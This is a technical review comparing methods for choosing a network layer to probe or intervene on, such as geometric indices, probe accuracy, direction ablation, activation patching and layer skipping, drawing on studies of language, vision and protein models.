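King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that curvature over tokens is lowest in the middle layers of two language models. In those layers, curvature also correlates weakly (about 0.15) with the model's uncertainty about the next token. This result concerns the model's own predictions, so it doesn't show which layer would suit another task.

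The invariance measures test whether small changes to a text leave its representation almost the same. Skean and colleagues made damaged copies of each prompt by splitting words and adding typos. InfoNCE and DiME measure how much better a copy matches another copy of the same prompt than copies of other prompts. LiDAR measures how tightly the copies of each prompt cluster.

Skean and colleagues report that all these measures correlate strongly with average task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M. The correlations were strongest for DiME, curvature and InfoNCE in that model, and for LiDAR and prompt entropy in BERT. In their earlier study, they found a correlation of −0.43 between prompt entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama 3 8B and performance on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but no such relationship in Mamba2 8B.

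These correlations would be hard to turn into a rule for choosing a layer. The measure that correlates most strongly with task scores depends on the model, and the main coefficient, distance correlation, has no sign, so it does not show whether high or low values are better. A higher DiME is supposed to mean a more robust representation, but other coefficients show that DiME was inversely related to task scores in Pythia 410M, so a user who picked the layer with the highest DiME would probably have done badly.

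### Why a correlation across layers proves little

The 24 layers of Pythia 410M are not 24 independent observations. Valeriani and colleagues found that consecutive layers on the plateau of the larger protein models shared over 90% of each protein's nearest neighbours. Both geometry and probe accuracy therefore tend to change gradually with depth, and two gradually changing curves often correlate by chance. The correlation between two unrelated series of 24 independent numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.2. For two unrelated random walks, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, the standard deviation is about 0.5, however long the walks are.

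Even a measure that correlates strongly with probe accuracy can lead to a poor choice of layer. Suppose the probe accuracies at six layers are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 82% and 70%. The layer number correlates with accuracy at 0.78, although it contains no information about the representations. Choosing the last layer gives 70%, 12 points below the best.

A stronger test would fix the rule before applying it to networks and tasks not used to design it. Researchers would measure the rule's regret, which is the best layer's accuracy minus the chosen layer's. They would compare this with the regret of rules that ignore geometry, such as always choosing the last layer or a fixed depth. They could also subtract the average layer-by-layer profile of other networks from both the geometric measure and the accuracy. If geometry is informative beyond depth, a network whose effective rank peaks unusually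 early, for example, should also have an unusually early best layer.

*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured regret for seven video and multimodal models. No single geometric measure consistently predicted how well a layer would perform. Effective rank was the best guide for classification and clustering, but the paper concludes that it is not a universal way to choose a layer.

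Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also measured intrinsic dimension, using each point's 100 nearest neighbours instead of two. How intrinsic dimension related to performance depended on the task, so neither a high nor a low value reliably indicates a good layer.

### The Stable Geometry Index

Batra and colleagues combine several measures into the Stable Geometry Index (SGI). They rescale each measurement across the network's layers to run from about 0 to 1, then add the terms to give each layer a score, G = R + C + S + P. The user picks the layer with the highest score.

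- R, the residual term, uses a plot of the logarithm of each singular value against the logarithm of its position in the list. A power law would give a straight line. If x is the rescaled R² of the best-fitting line, then R = (1 − x)², so layers that fit a power law poorly score higher.
- C, the capacity term, is Z(1 + Z), where Z is the effective rank on a rescaled logarithmic scale. It can reach 2.
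- S, the stability term, adds three parts and can reach almost 3. Two reward a low condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and the third rewards a high intrinsic dimension.
- P, the depth prior, is a rescaled version of d⁴(1 − d), where d is the layer's depth as a fraction of the network. It is highest at a depth of 0.8 and zero at the last layer.

The condition number is included because very small singular values can make a linear probe sensitive to noise. When Arputharaj and colleagues compared 260 vision models, the condition number correlated with the accuracy of their linear probe, but the correlation vanished when they classified images by their nearest neighbours instead. They conclude that the correlation mostly reflected how they fitted the probe, not the quality of the representation.

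Batra and colleagues tested SGI in 383 comparisons on encoders such as BERT. These are the results for SGI and some of the single measures:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Average gain over the last layer (points) | Chose one of the three best layers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGI | 1.20 | 51.7 |
| Effective rank | 0.45 | 42.8 |
| Always the last layer | 0.00 | 38.9 |
| Entropy | −0.29 | 39.7 |
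| Low condition number | −0.90 | 37.1 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 34.7 |
| IsoScore (how evenly the vectors fill all directions) | −2.07 | 35.2 |
| Best layer, found with labels | 3.00 | 100 |

SGI captured 40% of the possible gain of 3.00 points. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the best score is partly luck, which inflates the possible gain. Most of the single measures, including two that are part of SGI, did worse than always taking the last layer.

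Some of SGI's gain comes from P, a built-in prior that favors layers near 0.8 depth. Without P, the gain falls from 1.20 to 0.73 points, and the share of top-three choices falls from 51.7% to 44.9%. P therefore accounts for about two fifths of the gain in accuracy and more than half of the increase in top-three choices. In a 12-layer network, P adds a full point to layer 10's score and nothing to layer 12's, so it favors layer 10 over the last layer, which is the baseline for measuring SGI's gain.

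The ablations do not include P alone, which would mean always choosing the layer nearest 0.8 depth. But doubling P's weight cut the gain to 0.38 points, so a fixed depth would probably not have matched SGI. Removing effective rank cut the gain to zero, which also suggests that geometry matters.

More evidence comes from the 84 comparisons in which SGI chose a layer in the first fifth of the network, where P is close to zero. These comparisons had an average gain of 2.30 points and account for about two fifths of SGI's total gain. However, a user might get some of this gain without geometry, because the best layer is often early when the readout averages over tokens. SGI gained 2.48 points with that readout but only 0.58 with the CLS token. A fairer baseline would use a separate fixed depth for each readout, chosen on other models.

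The 383 comparisons cover only 12 models and 8 datasets, combined with different readouts, probes and data splits. The reported 95% interval for the gain, 0.85 to 1.54 points, is probably too narrow if it treats the comparisons as independent. SGI has no fitted coefficients, but its designers compared different versions of the formula on these same 383 cases. If those results influenced the final version, the formula's design depended partly on labels, even though using it requires none.

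The results on other models are mixed. Batra and colleagues applied SGI to four larger models and gained 0.9 to 5.1 points on each, but they tested each model on only two or three datasets. On the smaller decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, SGI gained 0.11 points out of a possible 1.60.

SGI also beat a supervised ELMo-style mix of all layers by 1.4 points when both used the CLS token. But that mix was a weak baseline because it did worse than the last layer alone, which it could have nearly matched by putting almost all its weight there. Choosing one layer with a small set of labelled examples would have been a better test.

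SGI can work well on one task and fail on another in the same network. In DistilBERT, a six-layer relative of BERT, the rank correlation between SGI and probe accuracy across layers was 0.94 when classifying single texts from the CLS token. When classifying pairs of sentences with a different readout, the correlation was −0.89, and selecting a layer by SGI gave layer 1, although layer 5 was best.

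### A measure that depends on the property

For a given set of texts and a given readout, effective rank, intrinsic dimension and SGI each pick one layer, regardless of what the user wants to know. In the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, sentence length was easiest to read in the early layers and became much harder to read around the start of the peak, where syntax and meaning became readable, so a rule that picks a single layer from the geometry of these sentences could not be right for both length and syntax.

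Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, propose a measure called J-lens loudness that does depend on the property. The user supplies a list V of tokens related to it, such as "left" and "up" for direction of movement. The method then estimates how strongly a hidden state inclines the model towards writing those tokens:

loudness = log Σ softmax(W · J(l) · h(l))_v, summed over the tokens v in V

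Here J(l) is a matrix that describes how a small change at layer l changes the final representation, averaged over many texts and positions. W is the model's output matrix, which turns a final representation into a score for every token. J(l) must be estimated once for each model, but this requires no labels. The rule is to take the layer with the highest average loudness.

Dimofte and colleagues tested this on two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that reasoned in text about how to move through a grid with walls. They cut the reasoning short at many points, made the model name its next move, and trained probes to predict that move from the hidden state. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe at the loudest layer, layer 15, reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 81.8% at the best layer and 25% by chance. In the Qwen model, the loudest layer was the best or tied for best, but they measured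 loudness at only nine layers.

These choices are good, but they were easy to make. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, and Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a layer by loudness does not clearly improve on taking a middle one.

Loudness was more useful for choosing tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random tokens was right 75.1% of the time on the loudest tokens and 65.5% on random ones. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed direction words and their neighbours, so the probe was not just detecting words such as "left". Loudness for words about the grid's layout did not predict how well the probes could decode direction, which suggests the measure is specific to the property being measured.

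But the method has had a real test only on direction. Dimofte and colleagues also tried to read the contents of the grid, but linear probes stayed near chance, so the researchers could not tell whether loudness finds the right layer for those contents. The method also needs a property that people can describe with a list of words, which is easier for direction than for a property like grammaticality.

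## Why probes and other measures point to different layers

The rules in the previous section are meant to find the layer where a probe is most accurate. Someone who asks which layers matter may instead want the layer where a property first becomes readable, the layer that changes the representation most, or the layer where interference damages the output most. Researchers who seem to disagree about a network may have measured different things.

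### Four answers in a three-layer network

Suppose an input has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the vector of one of its tokens starts at (0, 0). The first layer's attention copies the label from other tokens by adding (y, 0). The second layer adds (0, 10) regardless of the label, and the third adds nothing, so the token's states are (0, 0), (y, 0), (y, 10) and (y, 10). The network outputs the sign of the first coordinate.

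| Layer | State after it | Probe accuracy | Size of the update | Network's accuracy if we skip the layer | Network's accuracy if we set the first coordinate to zero after the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (y, 0) | 100% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | (y, 10) | 100% | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | (y, 10) | 100% | 0 | 100% | 50% |

A probe can read the label equally well at every layer from layer 1 onward. The representation changes most at layer 2, but that change does nothing for the label. Which layers seem important when they are disrupted depends on the kind of disruption. Skipping a layer tests what that layer adds, and only layer 1 adds anything the output needs. Setting a coordinate to zero tests everything the state has accumulated by that point, so layer 3 looks as important as layer 1 even though layer 3 adds nothing.

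Even "moves furthest" has more than one meaning. Layer 2 produces the largest displacement, but it shifts every input by the same amount, so the distances between inputs stay the same and CKA gives 0° for that step.

### Movement and class evidence in vision networks

De la Jara and colleagues, whose detector of unfamiliar images uses the whole path through the layers, also computed four depth profiles for each of several vision networks:

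- Movement is the size of a layer's update.
- Relational change is √(1 − CKA) between the states before and after the layer.
- The gain in class evidence is the rise in accuracy when they assign each image to the class with the nearest average state.
- The residual share is how much of the update remains after subtracting the average update for the image's class.

The four profiles peak at different layers of the same network. They also differ between networks of the same depth, such as two 12-layer vision transformers. In Swin and ConvNeXt, which process images in stages of different widths, some changes cluster around stage boundaries, while class evidence keeps building inside the longest stage.

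Across the layers of a network, movement and relational change had a median rank correlation of only 0.355, and the correlation was negative in two of the ten combinations of model and dataset. A layer that rotates all the states together moves every one of them without changing CKA, while a layer that moves the states of a few images past their neighbours can change CKA with little overall movement.

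A large update can also make classes harder to tell apart. Let B be the total variance between class averages and W the total variance within classes. The ratio B/W rises only if B grows by a larger percentage than W. Suppose B is 1 and W is 2. An update that raises B to 1.5 and W to 3.5 lowers the ratio from 0.50 to 0.43. A much smaller update that raises B to 1.2 and W to 2.1 increases the ratio to 0.57.

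De la Jara and colleagues then checked which profiles stay the same on new data by comparing profiles from photographs of objects with profiles from a dataset of 47 textures. The median correlation was 0.993 for movement, 0.933 for relational change and 0.912 for the residual share, but only 0.350 for the gain in class evidence. So the movement profile is close to a fixed property of the network, whereas the layer at which classes become separable depends heavily on the classes. If movement peaks at the same layer for objects and textures while the useful layer shifts, choosing the layer where movement peaks can't be right for both.

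Within the texture dataset, the depth at which a texture became recognisable also varied. The texture accounted for 32% of the variance, the network for 13%, and the specific pairing of texture and network for 54%. So even for one dataset, a network has no single depth at which every class becomes recognisable.

### Bracket depth in Pythia and Mamba

Measuring damage requires an intervention. The usual one takes the direction that a probe found and removes it from the hidden state while the network runs. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

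h′ = h − (h · w)w

and the researcher records how much worse the network does its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this at every layer of three small language models after fine-tuning them to track the depth of nested brackets. After the text "( [ ]", for example, one bracket is still open, so the depth is 1. Depths run from 0 to 10, which gives 11 possible labels.

The damage in the table is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost, averaged over four fine-tuned copies. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 11 in Pythia-160M and 23 in the other two models.

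| Model | Layer with the best probe | Probe accuracy there | Damage there | Layer with the most damage | Damage there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 98.8% | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 98.8% | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 99.0% | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

At the most damaged layers, removing a random direction instead of the probe's lowers accuracy by about half a percent or less, so the damage is specific to the probe's direction. In all three models, this damage peaks at an earlier layer than the probe's accuracy does. The contrast is clearest in Mamba, where removing the direction at layer 19 eliminates nearly half of the accuracy above chance, while removing it at layer 23, where the probe is most accurate, has almost no effect.

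The exact layer numbers are much less certain. Damage varied widely between the four copies, with standard deviations of 19 to 23 percentage points, so it might well have peaked at different layers in four other copies. The separation also appears on only one task. Jiang tested Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on two others, including one that required saying whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones so far. On these tasks, the best probe and the most damage in Pythia-160M were both at layer 11, although the damage was under 4%. In Mamba, no layer was clearly more sensitive to the probe's direction than to a random direction.

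### Ties between layers

Probe accuracy in Pythia-160M is at or near its ceiling from layer 6 onward, so layer 11 scores only slightly higher than the other layers in that range. When several layers are nearly tied, which one scores highest depends on small chance differences in how the probes are fit.

In a four-layer Mamba model that Jiang trained from scratch, probes scored exactly 100% at several neighbouring layers. Picking the layer with the highest score therefore gave layer 2 in two copies of the model and layer 3 in the other two. Removing the probe's direction lowered performance by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. Someone who averaged the four results would have concluded that the copies differed a lot in how much they depended on the direction, when only the chosen layer differed.

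Jiang therefore breaks ties by taking the earliest layer whose probe is within half a percentage point of the best. This rule identifies where a property becomes readable rather than where it is most readable. The expected layer, which averages the positions of the gains, is another measure of where a property becomes readable.

By this rule, the readable layer in the bracket task fell between 6 and 10 in the four copies of Pythia-160M. The most damaged layer in that model, layer 7, lies inside this range, so most of the apparent gap there may come from how we break ties. In the copies of Mamba-130M, the readable layer fell between 20 and 23, and the damage still peaks slightly before the property is fully readable.

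A mismatch can also come from an indexing error. In a common software library, the last hidden state that Pythia returns has already gone through a final normalisation, while an intervention on the last layer changes the state before it. For Mamba, one of each layer's two outputs is the residual stream before that layer's update. A researcher who probes one version and alters the other is comparing different vectors. Jiang made this mistake in earlier work and concluded that pretrained Mamba has no fragile layer. After the correction, pretrained Mamba showed the most damage of the three models.

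### Why damage does not show need

The intervention did not remove the information about bracket depth, so the table can't show that Mamba needs it at layer 19 and no longer needs it at layer 23. Jiang tested whether the information was still there by fitting a new probe to the altered states, and the new probe was about as accurate as the old one. In one four-layer model, accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.8%. Across 60 combinations of task, model and copy, 58 new probes came within two percentage points of the original score.

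Jiang explains the recovery with a state that holds the label twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first coordinate, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can use the second. If the network's output depends on the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though the label is still there. If the output depends on the second, its accuracy stays the same, even though the network needs the label as much as before. Neither result shows whether the network could work without the label.

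A real probe would probably use both of two equal copies of the label. With a penalty on large weights, it would weight them equally, and removing the direction (1, 1) would erase both. But removal can fail when the copies differ in size, as in h = (y, 3y). After the usual rescaling of coordinates, the probe again weights both copies equally, which corresponds to the direction (3, 1) in the original coordinates. Removing that direction leaves (−0.8y, 2.4y), from which the label can still be read perfectly.

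The drop in accuracy therefore measures fragility, meaning how much the network depends on one particular direction. A small drop may not measure even that, because undoing the rescaling gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary, and the direction can end up pointing where the states barely differ. In pretrained Mamba on the odd-or-even task, the states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, which helps explain why removing that direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%.

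To test whether a network needs a property, researchers have to remove it more thoroughly. Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. It fits a probe, removes the probe's direction, fits another probe to what is left, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a limit on the number of directions. The next step is to remove all these directions at once from the running network and compare the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

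Removing the whole subspace usually reduced accuracy much more than removing a single direction. On the two tasks without brackets, the four-layer models had lost between 0% and 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was removed. Removing the whole subspace raised the loss to between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, while removing random subspaces led to a loss of at most 3.9%. On bracket depth, the transformer lost 83% when 32 of its 128 dimensions were removed, compared with 4% for random ones. The networks therefore depended on information that had looked irrelevant.

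Pretrained models have wider states, and the erasure was usually incomplete even after removing 256 directions. It still reduced performance on the odd-or-even task by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, compared with 1% to 2% for removing random subspaces. The contrast is much weaker for bracket depth in Pythia, where the erasure reduced performance by 92% and removing random subspaces reduced it by 42%, because removing any 256 of the 768 dimensions does a lot of harm.

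The one exception was a copy of the four-layer Mamba. Removing 23 directions was enough to bring a new probe down to chance on the odd-or-even task, but the model still solved the task. It may have stored the answer in a nonlinear form, which this method does not remove.

Jiang erased the subspace at only one layer per model, so we know these models need the information somewhere near the layer where it becomes readable, but we don't know at which layer they need it most. The curve of damage across layers still comes from tests on single directions, and it shows where the network is fragile.

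Jiang cites an earlier case in which ways of locating a property disagreed, a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues on editing facts in language models, such as the city a model names as the location of a landmark. Causal tracing looks for the layers that hold such a fact by corrupting the input, restoring the original hidden state at one place, and recording how far the correct answer recovers. Jiang reports that Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit, although one would expect the layers it identifies to be the best ones.

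### Counting shapes in a vision transformer

In the bracket task, the property was readable at layers where removing one direction had little effect on performance. The reverse also occurs, and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both in one network. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used activation patching, which involves running the network on two images, copying one token's vector at one layer from the first run into the second, and checking whether the answer changes.

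The simplest pair is an image with two shapes, A and B, and the same image without B. Copying the token at B's position into the one-shape image changed the model's answer from one to two, but only in the early layers. This makes sense because the copy in effect inserts a shape.

In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-shape image to the one-shape image also changed the answer from one to two. This is more surprising, because A is in both images, so its token must by then have held something about the rest of the image. But linear probes could not read the exact count from such tokens with much accuracy until the final layers, where their accuracy exceeded 90% and copying the tokens no longer had any effect.

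The CLS token, from which the network produces its answer, showed the opposite order. Probes could decode the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only when done in the last layers.

| Token | Count readable by a probe | Copying the token changes the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shape in both images | Above 90% only in the final layers | Middle layers |
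| CLS | Above 90% from the middle layers | Final layers |

Huang and Chang suggest that attention in the middle layers is still collecting the count from the shapes' tokens and writing it into the CLS token. If so, replacing the CLS token early makes little difference because later layers continue to update it. Once attention finishes, the shapes' tokens still hold the count, but the network no longer uses it.

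The results after the last layer follow from the design, because no attention remains to carry anything from a shape's token to the answer. Copying that token can't affect the answer at that point, and copying the CLS token must. The real evidence comes from the middle layers, where the two tests required different amounts of information. The probe had to pick the exact count out of ten, whereas a token carrying only rough information about "more" or "fewer" could push the answer from one to two. In images with more shapes, copying a middle-layer token moved the answer in the right direction but often not all the way. For example, when the source had three shapes and the target had one, the answer rose to two but never to three. A probe that only had to separate few shapes from many might have done much better in the middle layers.

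Huang and Chang also used only 1,000 images and kept a quarter of them for testing, so a probe with 768 coordinates and ten classes had few training examples. This could make the tokens look less informative than they are, but it would not explain why the count is readable from the CLS token several layers before copying that token has any effect.

The mismatch can also occur within a single layer, so finding the right layer isn't enough. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed instructions to answer falsely (*Decodability is Not Causality*). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False"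 was most sensitive.

They then removed features in groups of 16. Removing features that were on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. But removing the features only on the probe's list moved the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. So a probe can respond strongly to features that have little effect on the answer, even at a layer where other features have a clear effect.

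### Removing whole layers

Removing a direction interferes with what earlier layers have accumulated, while skipping a layer tests whether the rest of the network can manage without that layer's update. The second test is useful for making models smaller. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of neighbouring layers from language models when the states before and after the block pointed in nearly the same direction. The models could lose many of their deeper layers this way and still do well on question-answering tests.

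Similarity takes little compute to measure and helps identify which layers a network can do without, but it can overstate or understate a layer's importance. In the three-layer network at the start of this section, layer 2 turns the state by 84° and is useless. A layer that turns (100, 0) into (100, y) changes the direction by only 0.6°, but it adds all the network's information about the label. Pruning by similarity works to the extent that such small but essential updates are rare, and only testing the pruned model can show whether they are.

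In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the effect of skipping layers. According to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), by Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, they found that the layers' contributions drop sharply around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later computation much less than skipping one in the first. They concluded that late layers mostly refine the prediction and build little that other layers use.

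Siji and colleagues applied the same approach to 26 protein models, which treat amino acids as tokens. They skipped one layer at some positions in a protein and measured how much the later layers changed at other positions. In most of the models, early and middle layers had the largest effects. In the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, skipping a layer in the second half often changed very little, and these late layers were also highly similar to each other as measured by CKA.

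This measure puts late layers at a disadvantage. The last layer has no later layers to affect, so its measured effect is zero however much it improves the prediction. A late layer may also matter a great deal for the token at its own position, which the test leaves out. Siji and colleagues also measured the change in the model's final output, which avoids the first problem but not the second, since they again looked only at other positions. A small effect in these tests means that other computations don't build on the layer, but removing it everywhere could still do harm. Similarly, the layers in the tunnel effect hardly improved probe accuracy, but resetting their weights sharply lowered the network's accuracy.

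The protein models also allow a comparison between influence and readability. Siji and colleagues used each layer to predict the effects of mutations in 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In ESM-2, the early layers had strong effects on later computation, but the predictions improved little over the first half of the network. Those layers seem to do preparatory work that improves predictions only later in the network. Part of the delay may come from the method, which applied the model's final decoder to every layer. In the tabular models described earlier, applying the final decoder to early layers made them look much less informative than they were.

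The finding that early layers have the most influence doesn't hold for every transformer. In ESM3, which accepts both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of a protein, skipping early layers had relatively little effect, and predictions stayed nearly flat over the first 60% of the layers. Over those layers, the representations of a protein's sequence and of its structure were very similar, and then they diverged. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form.

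### Waiting for a direction to settle

If the direction that encodes a property keeps turning from layer to layer, it might be best to measure it after it stops. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) is based on this idea and follows 17 concepts, such as negation, sentiment and deception, through 29 language models. For each concept, Henry collected about 250 pairs of texts, with only one text in each pair expressing the concept. The concept's direction at a layer is the difference between the two group averages, scaled to length 1. Its separation is the distance between those averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

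Separation usually rises and falls several times over depth. Henry divides the network at the low points, so that each region contains one peak, and follows the direction through each region. Between the first and last layers of a region, the direction turned a lot, with a mean cosine of 0.285, or an angle of about 73°. Noise in the estimates can't explain most of this, because directions computed from two halves of the same data at one layer had a mean cosine of 0.970 in seven of the eight models that Henry checked. (The check used the layers with the highest separation, where the estimates are probably least noisy.)

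Henry then took the direction from the last layer of the region and applied it one layer later, at what the paper calls the handoff layer. To compare this layer with the layer of highest separation, Henry removed the concept's direction at each one separately and measured how much separation remained at the end of the network. The handoff layer did better in 341 of 493 model-concept combinations (69%).

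But the handoff layer always comes at the same depth as the peak or later. Late interventions do better on this test because they leave the network fewer layers in which to rebuild the difference between the groups. Henry therefore compared the handoff layers with other layers at about the same depth. The handoff layers did better in only 263 of the 493 cases (53%), which is no better than chance. Their advantage over the most separable layer comes from depth, and nothing suggests that a settled direction adds to it.

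An earlier version of this control seemed to show the opposite, with the handoff layer winning 94.5% of the time. In that version, Henry removed directions at all of a concept's handoff layers (between two and three on average) but at only one comparison layer. The advantage disappeared once both sides had the same number of layers.

The procedure also doesn't test the original idea very directly. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, described a rule that waited until the direction turned by less than a set amount. In the August revision, Henry explains that the code never used such a rule. It chooses the handoff layer only from the low points in the separation curve, and 45% of the regions end at the network's last layer. Where there was a next layer, the directions at the two layers had a mean cosine of 0.83, so the direction was still turning by roughly 34° in one step. A rule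 that waited for the turning to stop might choose other layers, and it would need the same comparison at equal depth.

### Choosing a measure for the question

These results conflict only if we expect one layer to be best for everything. For each question, the table lists a suitable measure and the easiest mistake to make when using that measure.

| Question | Measure | Easy mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
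| Which layer should I store for a classifier? | Probe accuracy on held-out data | Treating a tiny lead as a real difference |
| Where does the property become readable? | The earliest layer close to the best score, or the expected layer | Forgetting that the answer depends on the probe |
| Where does the representation change most? | Displacement for movement, CKA for relations between inputs | Assuming that the change concerns the property |
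| Can the state at this layer change the answer? | Activation patching | Assuming that a probe must be able to read what the patch carries |
| Does the network need the property at this layer? | Removing directions until a new probe fails, compared with random directions | Removing only one direction |
| Does the network need this layer's update? | Skipping the layer and measuring the output | Judging by similarity alone |

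The first row is enough for a hospital that wants to classify scans, or for a monitor that only reads hidden states, as long as the monitor's accuracy holds up on new data. Someone who wants to change a network's behaviour should try the change at several layers and compare the results, because neither the best probe nor the best tracing result reliably identifies the layer where the change will work.
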